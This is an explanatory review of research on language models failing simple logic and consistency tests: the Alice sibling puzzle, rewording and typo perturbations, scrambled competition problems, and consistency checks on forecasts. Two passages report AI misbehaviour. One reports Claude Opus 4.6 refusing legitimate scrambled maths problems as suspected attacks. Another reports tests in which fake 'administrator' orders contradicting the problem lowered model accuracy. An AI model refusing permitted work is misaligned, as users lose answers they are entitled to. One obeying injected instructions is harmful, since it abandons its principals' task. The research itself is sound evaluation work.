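# Do language models fail simple logical and consistency tasks, and what do such failures imply for complex deployment?

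## What is a simple logical task, and what counts as failing it?

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked language models this question: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because the brother has Alice's M sisters and also Alice. If she has four brothers and two sisters, he has three sisters. The researchers wanted a problem far easier than the olympiad and graduate exams on which these models score highly, so that a failure would be hard to excuse. Many of the models failed, answering correctly almost every time for some values of N and M and almost never for others.

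Such results may mean that the model has a real weakness that the examination score didn't reveal, which should worry people who give it long or consequential work. Or the easy question may have been a poor test. Deciding between these readings requires some care about what "simple" and "fail" mean.

The Alice question is simple because it contains nearly every fact a solver needs, and the rule for combining those facts fits in one sentence. The solver must also assume that all the siblings share the same parents. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and in one later version they replace siblings with friends and add a sentence to remove the ambiguity. They also wrote easier control questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). A model that answers all three correctly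 can read the sentence, add small numbers and work out that Alice is a girl. The only other step in the original question is counting Alice among her brother's sisters.

A task can have a simple rule but a lot of input. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) describe a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and ask whether one person stands in front of another. Their main series of tests ranges from 4 people to 1,024. The ordering rule stays the same, though the longer lists are plainly more demanding to read.

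### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The pick is a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one.

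Suppose a model is about to write the number of sisters and gives the correct answer, "3", a probability of 0.7 and "2" a probability of 0.3. At a temperature (T) of 1, it answers incorrectly in about three runs out of ten. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.49 and 0.09 before rescaling, so it answers incorrectly about 16% of the time. At T = 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so every run should be identical.

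In practice, runs at temperature zero still differ. *GYROval* (2026) cites a warning about this in Anthropic's documentation and an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different texts from 1,000 runs. A common explanation, repeated in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), is that the hardware's arithmetic gives slightly different intermediate values, and a tiny difference can change which token scores highest. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), instead attributes the differences mainly to servers processing requests in batches whose size varies with load. When the lab used software whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, which supports its explanation.

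Estimates of the variation between runs differ. *PromptResponse* (2026) summarises work by Atil and colleagues, who saw accuracy change by up to 15% between runs at settings meant to rule out variation. *M-GATE* (2026) describes a change of a few points, and more for models that write at length before answering, because an early difference can grow as the text continues. Individual results can also change while the total stays about the same. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, each succeeded close to 96% of the time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

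Reasoning models are language models that write at length because they have been trained to produce intermediate steps before they answer. A model that must answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) points to theoretical results showing that many step-by-step problems need more. Each extra token allows another round of computation. Many reasoning models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much of this text they write, and the same model can fail a question at low effort and solve it at high effort.

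Developers usually report a model's ability as a score on a benchmark, which is a set of questions with an answer key. The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. A score of 80% doesn't show whether the model would get the same questions right if they were asked again or reworded.

### Four kinds of failure

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, divide failures into plain poor performance and performance that looks adequate but proves unstable. Instability takes several forms, and each needs its own test. With four brothers and two sisters in the family, a model can go wrong in these ways:

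1. It gives a wrong answer, such as "two". To catch this, the tester needs to know the right answer.
2. It changes its answer after an answer-preserving change. It says "three" for Alice and "two" when the girl's name is Zoe. Any controlled change to a question is a perturbation, and an answer-preserving one leaves either the correct answer or the method for reaching it as it was. New values of N and M qualify, since M + 1 still works, but the tester then has to compare whether the answers are correct, because the answers themselves should differ.
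3. It contradicts itself on linked questions. It says that the family has three girls and that the brother has two sisters, although every girl in the family is his sister. Consistency, in the sense that matters here, is agreement among the answers to such linked questions, whether or not they are correct. The tester can detect a contradiction without an answer key, but cannot tell from the contradiction alone which answer is wrong.
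4. It gives a different outcome when someone repeats the identical question. This is a lack of run-to-run consistency, and the random draw described above is enough to produce it.

The last kind gets confused with the others. If a tester rewords a question and the answer flips, the new wording may be the cause, or the answer might have flipped anyway. Jiang and Zhai therefore sent each original question again unchanged, and compared how often the model's first answer matched its answer to the repeat and to the reworded version. They caution that the gap between the two rates does not cleanly isolate the effect of wording, because a model may be less certain about one wording than the other.

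### What one accuracy figure hides

Jiang and Zhai also give a convenient way to keep score when each question comes in two versions. Let R be the share of questions that the model gets right in both versions, D the share it gets wrong in both, and U the share where it gets exactly one right. The three add up to 100%. A question in R earns full marks on both versions and a question in U earns half of the available marks, so mean accuracy is R + U/2. For yes/no questions the two answers match whenever both are right or both are wrong, so agreement is R + D. (With open-ended questions, two wrong answers can differ from each other, and agreement may be lower than R + D.)

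Here are two imaginary models answering yes/no questions:

| | R | D | U | Mean accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Model B | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80% | 60% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy. But if a task requires the right answer however the question is presented, model A succeeds on 80% of questions and model B on 60%. This stricter measure, R, is robust correctness.

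These two models are the extreme cases. Suppose each scores 80% on each version, missing 20 questions in every 100. R is 80 if a model misses the same 20 both times, and 60 if the two sets of misses don't overlap. Scores of 80% on both versions are compatible with any R from 60 to 80, so finding a model's R requires matching its answers question by question. Real models fall between the extremes. For example, GPT-5-mini scored 70% and 72% on two wordings of the ordering task, but got exactly one of the two right in about a third of pairs.

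Model B is not necessarily always the worse choice, because asking each question in both wordings reveals every one of its errors as a disagreement. Model A makes the same mistakes in both wordings, so this check can't detect them.

Agreement needs its own correction, since a model that favours one answer will often agree with itself by chance. If it says "yes" with probability q regardless of the question, two of its answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 82% for q = 0.9. Jiang and Zhai subtract this chance level from the observed agreement and divide the result by one minus the chance level. A model with q = 0.9 and 91% agreement then scores (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

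### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish knowing a rule from applying it on a given occasion, and in 1965 Noam Chomsky named the two competence and performance. A speaker who knows a language's grammar can still produce an ungrammatical sentence, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) lists memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue among the reasons. Millière and Rathkopf adapt the distinction to machines without assuming that machines know anything. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

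Good performance and competence can occur without each other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a well-prepared student may panic and fail. A model that answered sums from a giant memorised table would resemble the student who cheats. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) illustrates the other case with a question about the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so failing the question is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. The form of a question can also hide competence. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment by Hu and Frank on the pair "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better English than when the researchers checked which one the model gave the higher probability.

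Someone determined to credit a model with competence can use this defence to blame any failure on the form of the question or the test conditions, and then no result could count against the model. Jiang and Zhai avoid this by attaching a behavioural condition to the claim of competence. The model must correctly answer every problem in a specified family that follows one rule, in every equivalent wording, so a single failure breaks the condition.

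*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes a seemingly opposite view, that failing one test does not prove a capacity absent. The two views are compatible because they concern different claims. A model that fails once may still have the rule somewhere inside it, but the failure refutes the claim that it has robust competence, meaning that it applies the rule wherever the rule holds. A person who relies on the model's answers needs it to have robust competence, or something close to it.

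No finite test can prove robust competence. A puzzle about a line of people can include any number of people, and even short questions allow more names and wordings than anyone could try, so a perfect score covers only the cases tested. When a system picks its words at random, one wrong answer disproves the claim that it is always right, but not the claim that it is almost always right. Testing that weaker claim requires repeating the question. Nezhurina and colleagues collected at least 30 runs for each combination of model, problem version and style of instruction.

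### The origin of perturbation tests

The method comes from software engineering. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses the problem that testers often have no independent way to know the right output. For example, it may be impractical to check that a program has found the shortest route through a large network of two-way roads. But the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. If the distances differ, the program has a bug, though they can also match and both be wrong.

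They proposed building new tests from ones the program had already passed. In one example, a faulty program solves three equations correctly, but when two of the equations are swapped, which cannot affect the solution, it reports that no solution exists. Substituting the first solution back into the equations would not have revealed the bug, because that solution was correct.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied the same idea to factual knowledge. They wrote 328 sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact and had models fill in the blank in paraphrases such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ...". BERT-large got 48.1% of facts right in the standard wording and gave matching answers to 61.1% of paraphrase pairs. It got 65.7% of facts right in at least one wording but only 29.5%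 in all of them, so an estimate of its factual knowledge could more than double depending on which count was used. BERT is long obsolete, but Jiang and Zhai found the same kind of gap between accuracy on one wording and accuracy on both in GPT-5 and Qwen3.5.

Elazar and colleagues distinguished correctness from consistency, and their results show that a system can be consistent but mostly wrong. A trivial program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. They also trained a smaller BERT model to give matching answers to paraphrases. When they left out continued training on the facts themselves, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

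## Do answers change when only the numbers, names or wording change?

The BERT tests asked for facts. The Alice question asks for a small calculation, so it can show whether a model that succeeds once will succeed again with different numbers. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, the preprint of their study, listed four versions of the question:

| Version | Alice's siblings, in the order stated | Correct answer |
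|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

Each version ended with the question of how many sisters Alice's brother has, followed by one of three instructions. One only specified the format of the final answer, another also encouraged the model to think carefully, and the third required it to write nothing but the answer. Nezhurina and colleagues collected 60 GPT-4 runs per version, twice their minimum, which is enough to distinguish a large difference between versions from chance.

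GPT-4 answered version 4 correctly almost every time and version 3 almost never. This gap appeared under all three instructions, so letting the model write out its steps did not remove it. The numbers may not fully explain the gap, because version 3 also mentions the sisters first, while version 4 mentions the brothers first. But neither the numbers nor the order matters to a solver who applies the rule.

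These swings are hidden in the averages over the four versions, which were 0.48 for GPT-4, 0.51 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.59 for GPT-4o. No other conventional model in the comparison averaged above 0.4, and some, such as Command R+, never answered correctly. The weaker models sometimes reached the right number through incorrect reasoning, and the researchers read those responses and counted them as failures.

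Asking several times and taking the most common answer would not have helped, because the most common answer was wrong on the low-scoring versions. The wrong answers also tended to come with confident explanations, which makes them harder for users to catch.

The researchers also ran each of the three easier control questions 60 times, choosing the numbers of siblings so that the correct answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2. Models that scored near zero on the original question did well on all three controls, and the large swings mostly disappeared. A model could count the girls in a family and still miscount a boy's sisters. Because the controls test each skill separately, the models may still have difficulty combining them. Nezhurina and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that the models fail to recognise the same problem structure from one version to the next.

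### Reasoning models on the same puzzles

Reasoning models did much better on average, but most of them kept the swings. To test them, Nezhurina and colleagues dropped the original puzzle, since newer models might have trained on it, and used one about male and female friends, in six versions. They compared the scores with standard benchmarks, including MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science):

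| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.973 | 0.715 | 0.588 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.945 | 0.652 | 0.537 |
| o1-mini | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.529 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 0.900 | 0.537 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.943 | 0.621 | 0.003 |

The "distilled" models are smaller models trained on text written by a stronger reasoning model. The distilled Qwen model beats s1.1-32B, a model of the same size, on both benchmarks, but it gets almost nothing right on the friends puzzle, with a score of 0.003. Guessing any number under ten would do better, so the low score probably comes from a systematic mistake, such as misreading the question the same way whatever the numbers were, rather than from random fluctuation.

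The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview varied far less. o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 0.7 across the friends puzzle and two longer puzzles, while the largest conventional models stayed below 0.2. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that the closed models' training data included similar puzzles. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a paper about training data for reasoning models, also reports that distilled models' scores on the friends puzzle varied widely. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

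### Had some models already seen the puzzle?

The researchers released the Alice question in mid-2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. The model answered all four versions almost perfectly, and did the same when Bob replaced Alice. Its accuracy fell sharply on a puzzle that the researchers had not published before the model's release. That puzzle has much the same structure but includes both Alice and Bob, as sister and brother.

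The researchers suspected contamination, meaning that the published puzzle was in the training data, and tested whether contamination could produce this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored close to zero on the original puzzle. They trained it further on generated examples of that puzzle, mixed with general instruction data. Its scores rose to nearly 1 on most versions, and it also handled the puzzle with Bob in place of Alice, but it still failed on the puzzle with both characters.

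This shows that training on a puzzle is enough to produce the pattern, but not that Anthropic's training data contained the puzzle. The two-character puzzle may also be somewhat harder. Either way, a test that only swaps names can miss a model that has learned one puzzle and little else, since the fine-tuned Llama model still answered correctly when the name was changed to Bob.

### Is the question ambiguous?

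The question is arguably badly written, since it doesn't say that the siblings have the same parents. In version 4, "Alice's brother" could also mean any of four boys.

The ambiguity might explain some wrong answers, but it doesn't explain the swings in scores between versions well. All four versions leave out the same fact about parents, so the omission should lower all four scores. Version 3 is clearer than version 4 about who "Alice's brother" is, because it has only one brother, yet GPT-4 failed version 3 and passed version 4. The swings also persist in the friends puzzle, which removes the ambiguity.

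Nezhurina and colleagues themselves stress that their puzzles lack variety. Testing a handful of versions of a few closely related puzzles can prove that a weakness exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. They also softened their claims, from a breakdown in all leading models in the preprint to a deficit in most of them in the journal version.

### Grade-school problems from templates

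A broader test already existed by the end of 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and turned each into a template with slots for names and numbers. Filling the slots again gives a new problem with a known answer. The models of the time coped better with new names than with new numbers. (The study's largest drops came from adding an irrelevant clause, which is a different kind of test.)

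Nezhurina and colleagues think GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled the new versions well, so they don't see these results as a breakdown in strong models. If they are right, a swing from near 0 to near 1 was unusual even for the models of 2024, and the Alice question is particularly hard for reasons that aren't obvious from its length.

### New names, new sentence forms and a new order

In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025) tested several changes separately in one experiment. Their puzzles list premises such as "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful" and "Alice is not noisy", and ask whether a conclusion follows. No puzzle needs more than three steps. They trained small open-weight models on 100,000 puzzles to answer yes or no without written reasoning, and then changed the test puzzles.

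These are the trained Llama 3.1 8B's percentage scores on three-step puzzles. Guessing would score 50. The first column covers puzzles generated with the same recipe as the training data, and the other two cover puzzles generated with different recipes.

| Change | Training recipe | Second recipe | Third recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| New names | 96.8 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| New adjectives | 96.4 | 95.6 | 97.6 |
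| "If ... then" instead of "or" | 76.0 | 66.0 | 60.8 |

Changing the names barely hurt the model's performance. But when the wording switched between "If Alice is not noisy then Alice is cheerful" and "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful", which mean the same thing, most of what the model had learned did not carry over.

Repeating or reordering the premises also lowered accuracy. When the researchers appended ten copies of premises already in the list, accuracy across puzzles of all depths from the second recipe fell from 99.0% to 93.2%. Moving the single-fact premises, such as "Alice is not noisy", to the front lowered it to 89.5%. Adding repeated or reordered premises to the training data recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and after training on reordered premises, the model did worse than before on three-step puzzles from the third recipe. Ariyani and colleagues infer that the model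 had learned shortcuts tied to how its training puzzles looked.

o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, scored between 99.2% and 100% on every set when instructed to work step by step, without special training. The third recipe already repeats some premises, so o3-mini handled repetition in that form. Its few errors came from reading "podgy" and "overweight" as synonyms, a reasonable reading, though the puzzle treats them as unrelated. GPT-4o, given the same instruction, got only 53% to 72% of the three-step puzzles right. The researchers tested the "if ... then" wording only on their trained Llama model, so o3-mini's scores are encouraging but don't show how it would handle that change.

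### Typos, stray characters and paraphrases

Real users misspell words, paste in stray characters and phrase things oddly. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied changes like these to popular benchmarks. A judge model, with people labelling a smaller sample, checked whether the changed questions kept the information needed to answer them, and 99.8% did.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost to the most damaging change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

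| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters added at the edges | Extra context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and spacing changes lowered every model's score by several points, including those of the two commercial models. Paraphrasing barely lowered most models' scores. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that it may have tidied the language and made some questions easier to process. Paraphrases written by people in a hurry might lower scores more.

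The conditions were unfavourable to the commercial models, because the researchers told models to give only the letter of an answer and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. To test whether more reasoning would help, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its steps on three of the most harmful word-level changes. This raised accuracy overall, but the average accuracy lost to the changes only shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

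*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for the older GPT-4o. On 100 grade-school problems, its accuracy rose from 42% to 90% when it worked step by step, then fell to 70% when typos swapped letters in the problems.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the changes and how much comes from some questions being harder than others. For example, models A and B from the previous section both have 80% accuracy, so the variance of their right-or-wrong results is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Model A gives the same result on both versions of every question, so all of its variance comes from differences between questions. Model B gets 40% of its questions right in only one version. Each of those questions has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between its two versions, and together they contribute 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The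 changes therefore account for 0.10/0.16, or 62.5%, of model B's variance.

For most of the open-weight models this share was about half, and for the commercial models it was above a quarter. These are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each version once and cannot separate the effect of a typo from the variation between identical runs. The same problem affects the drops in the table. Picking the most damaging of several changes also tends to select results that were low partly by chance, at least for a model such as GPT-5 whose randomness users can't turn off.

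Even modest drops in score can change how models rank. Applying a single type of change to a benchmark altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A buyer who picks the top model on a clean benchmark may therefore get one that would rank lower if the questions contained a few typos.

### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made far more drastic changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. They tested 13 changes on eight models. Some reverse the letters of every word, interleave two problems character by character, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. For nearly all of them, the researchers gave the model the rule for decoding the text, and the underlying problem stayed the same.

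GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the open-weight models the average loss reached 54%, and a few models got nothing right on some of the changes. Gemini's scores also varied widely between changes. On the 2024 problems it scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, which would place it among the worst, but it mostly refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it treat scrambled text as an attempted attack. Refusing a strange-looking prompt is a different fault from getting the mathematics wrong, though both leave a user with a legitimate request without a correct answer.

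The milder changes, which added double negatives or substituted defined terms, had comparatively little effect on any model's accuracy, so the large drops don't show that ordinary rewording makes models fail. Decoding a zigzag grid is a second task on top of the mathematics, and it is especially awkward for a system that reads tokens rather than letters. Answers longer than 32,000 tokens also counted as wrong, and on one grid task the smallest model averaged 27,000 tokens per answer and got none right.

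Golikov and colleagues also tested models without making them decode altered text. They put several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. Every open-weight model did worse on a problem when it came after others, while the closed models were less affected. So strange text does not explain all of the fragility.

Rewording can still sharply reduce accuracy when an expert designs it to. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that people edited competition problems to exploit their conventions and unstated assumptions while keeping the answers the same. On one problem, the edits cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model, from 70% to 20%. This is a single example from a search for weaknesses, so it shows that such edits exist but not how often users would come across them by chance.

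### Surface changes and impossible questions

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that surface changes no longer cause problems for stronger models. The study turns the same 100 problems used in GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests. Some tests reword a problem, damage its spelling, change its layout or surround it with irrelevant text, at up to five levels of severity. Others add conflicting instructions or make the problem impossible to answer.

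The small reasoning model o4-mini, from 2025, solved 98% of the unchanged problems. It scored between 96% and 99% on the tests that changed wording, spelling, layout or context, even though the scoring gave more weight to heavier changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash also stayed close to its original score of 94%. Among the weaker models, GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to about 65% when the tests added a lot of unnecessary context, and phi4-mini fell from 72% to 47% when they corrupted the spelling.

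Conflicting instructions lowered the accuracy of all four models. These tests leave the problem unchanged but append suggestions or commands that contradict it, at five levels of explicitness, up to fake orders from an "administrator". The two stronger models lost more than a fifth of their starting accuracy only at the most explicit level, while GPT-4o-mini lost that much at the second level.

All four models declined or flagged 92% to 95% of the unanswerable questions that left out essential information. When a question instead rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise carried on with the arithmetic. Phi4-mini declined or flagged 47% of these questions, although it was the weakest at the ordinary problems.

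Every model had instructions to return a final number, which may have encouraged them to calculate rather than object. The instructions can't fully explain the results, though, because the models still objected to missing information under the same instructions. The scoring is a bigger concern because GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, judged the responses to unanswerable questions. Golsefid acknowledges that human reviewers still need to check a sample of its judgements.

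### Which changes still matter

Changing only the names seems to do little harm, even for a small model. Changing the numbers produced the most dramatic failures, but those were in models from 2024 and open-weight reasoning models from early 2025. Changes to wording and order are still a serious problem for small models that answer immediately, but much less so for models that reason first. Typos still lower strong models' scores by a few points, at least when the models answer with little or no reasoning. The failure to object to an impossible premise is more troubling, because o4-mini was no better at objecting than GPT-4o-mini. Better reasoning evidently didn't fix the problem in that case, and none of these studies tests for it in a larger model.

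The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and their developers have all since announced newer ones. The studies tested those three on typos or scrambled text, not on new numbers or ordinary paraphrases. None of the studies gives a current flagship model simple questions with new numbers and wording, at full reasoning effort, and repeats each version dozens of times. Without such a test, anyone who says the Alice problem is solved is relying on the general improvement of models, while the evidence that it persists comes from models that few people still use.

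## Do models contradict themselves on logically linked questions?

Testers usually know the right answer to a reworded sum, but nobody knows the right answer to many of the questions people want to ask a model. No one can yet check a forecast about 2035, for example, and lawyers disagree about who deserves bail. Testers can still find some errors on such questions by checking whether a model's answers contradict each other. If a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of not passing, at least one of those forecasts is wrong, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

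The tests in this section rely on a few kinds of logical link:

| Link | Example | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Is the ground wet?" and "Is the ground not wet?" | One "yes" and one "no" |
| Contraposition | "If it is raining, the ground is wet" and "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining" | Both true or both false |
| Transitivity | Amy is in front of Bob, and Bob is in front of Dan | Amy is in front of Dan |
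| Probability | The chance that a bill passes and the chance that it does not | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |

Counting contradictions also gives a minimum error rate. If 30 out of 100 pairs of answers contradict each other, at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong, which is 15%. The true rate may be much higher, because two wrong answers can agree. In one of the ordering tests by Jiang and Zhai, GPT-4.1 gave conflicting answers on 32.7% of pairs, so its error rate had to be at least 16%, and the actual rate was 27%.

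### Chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this method for systems that may become better than any human judge, as chess engines already have. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and no person can reliably say what the rating should be. But on a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position can't change who is winning.

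The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared the engine's ratings before and after these changes. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Most of the failures disappeared when the engine searched eight times as many positions. When the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to look for positions with the largest disagreement, they found up to nine times as many large failures as with random sampling. A system can therefore be superb on average and still make occasional blunders that a beginner could spot, and random testing will understate how many of them a determined opponent could find.

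Language models from 2023 contradicted themselves far more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its negation. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. They took the median of several runs, which reduces the effect of random variation. In a related test with paraphrased questions, they estimated that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large discrepancies.

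GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, failing 58.8% of checks compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both are the probability that A and B happen together. These figures can't be compared directly with the negation figures because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two products before applying the 0.2 threshold, so a gap of only 0.04 counted as a failure.

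The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions from the records of 1,560 suspects, then altered the records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it after the researchers made the record worse. It is hard to think of a defensible rule under which an additional felony helps a suspect get bail, even though people can disagree about whether a particular suspect should get it.

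### The price of a contradiction

Fluri and colleagues used a different scale for each check, so they couldn't say whether a failure of Bayes' rule was worse than a failure of negation. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues solved this by calculating how much money a trader could make from a forecaster's mistakes.

Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.5 and "not A" a probability of 0.6, and will buy bets at those prices. A trader can sell the forecaster one ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if A happens and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not A happens, making a risk-free profit of 10 cents, which is called arbitrage.

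If prices were fixed, the trader could repeat the trick forever and make unlimited money from every contradiction, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves an event's price from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. In this example, the trader does best by moving A from 0.5 to about 0.45 and "not A" from 0.6 to about 0.55. If A happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the first bet and gains 11.7 cents on the second. If A doesn't happen, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 cents on the second. The contradiction is measured by the guaranteed profit, which is about one cent, or 0.01, either way.

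The measure penalizes the same error more heavily near certainty. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score about 0.057. This makes sense because confusing a 1% risk with an 11% risk is a bigger mistake than confusing 50% with 60%.

Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a violation. By this standard, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, violated the negation rule on 58% of questions taken from prediction markets and gave conflicting forecasts for 56% of paraphrased pairs. Ordinary variation between runs probably explains some of these violations, because the threshold is fairly strict and the researchers sent each question separately.

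### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

The researchers used questions whose outcomes were already known, which let them compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The table gives the correlation between forecasters' arbitrage scores and their Brier scores. A value near 1 means forecasters with larger contradictions were also less accurate.

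| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency correlated with accuracy overall, but the result depends heavily on the check. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks without knowing anything. This forecaster fails the conditional check in the top row, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional check was the most informative.

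The evidence comes from a small group of models, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, also predicted the Brier scores, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined arbitrage score was only a slightly better predictor. A statistical version of the consistency measure predicted them better than either, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

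Contradictions can signal poor forecasts, but removing them doesn't necessarily improve the forecasts. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer a set of linked questions, then adjusted its forecasts toward the prices that the trader would set. The adjusted forecasts contradicted each other less on the rules used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably do better on other rules or become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

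### Contradictions in a model's word probabilities

Testers can also look for contradictions in the probabilities a model computes before it writes anything. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions helpfully. For example, a model that supports "dog" as the next word after "A Golden Retriever is a" should also support "mammal". The researchers first rescaled the probabilities, because several acceptable words compete for the same place in the sentence.

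A model counted as consistent on an example if it satisfied the rule better than a model that gave every statement a probability of 0.5. On negation, the models were consistent on only 16% to 23% of examples. On rules like the dog-and-mammal one, larger models did worse than smaller ones. The smallest Gemma 3 model was consistent on 79.7% of examples, and the largest one tested on 45.2%.

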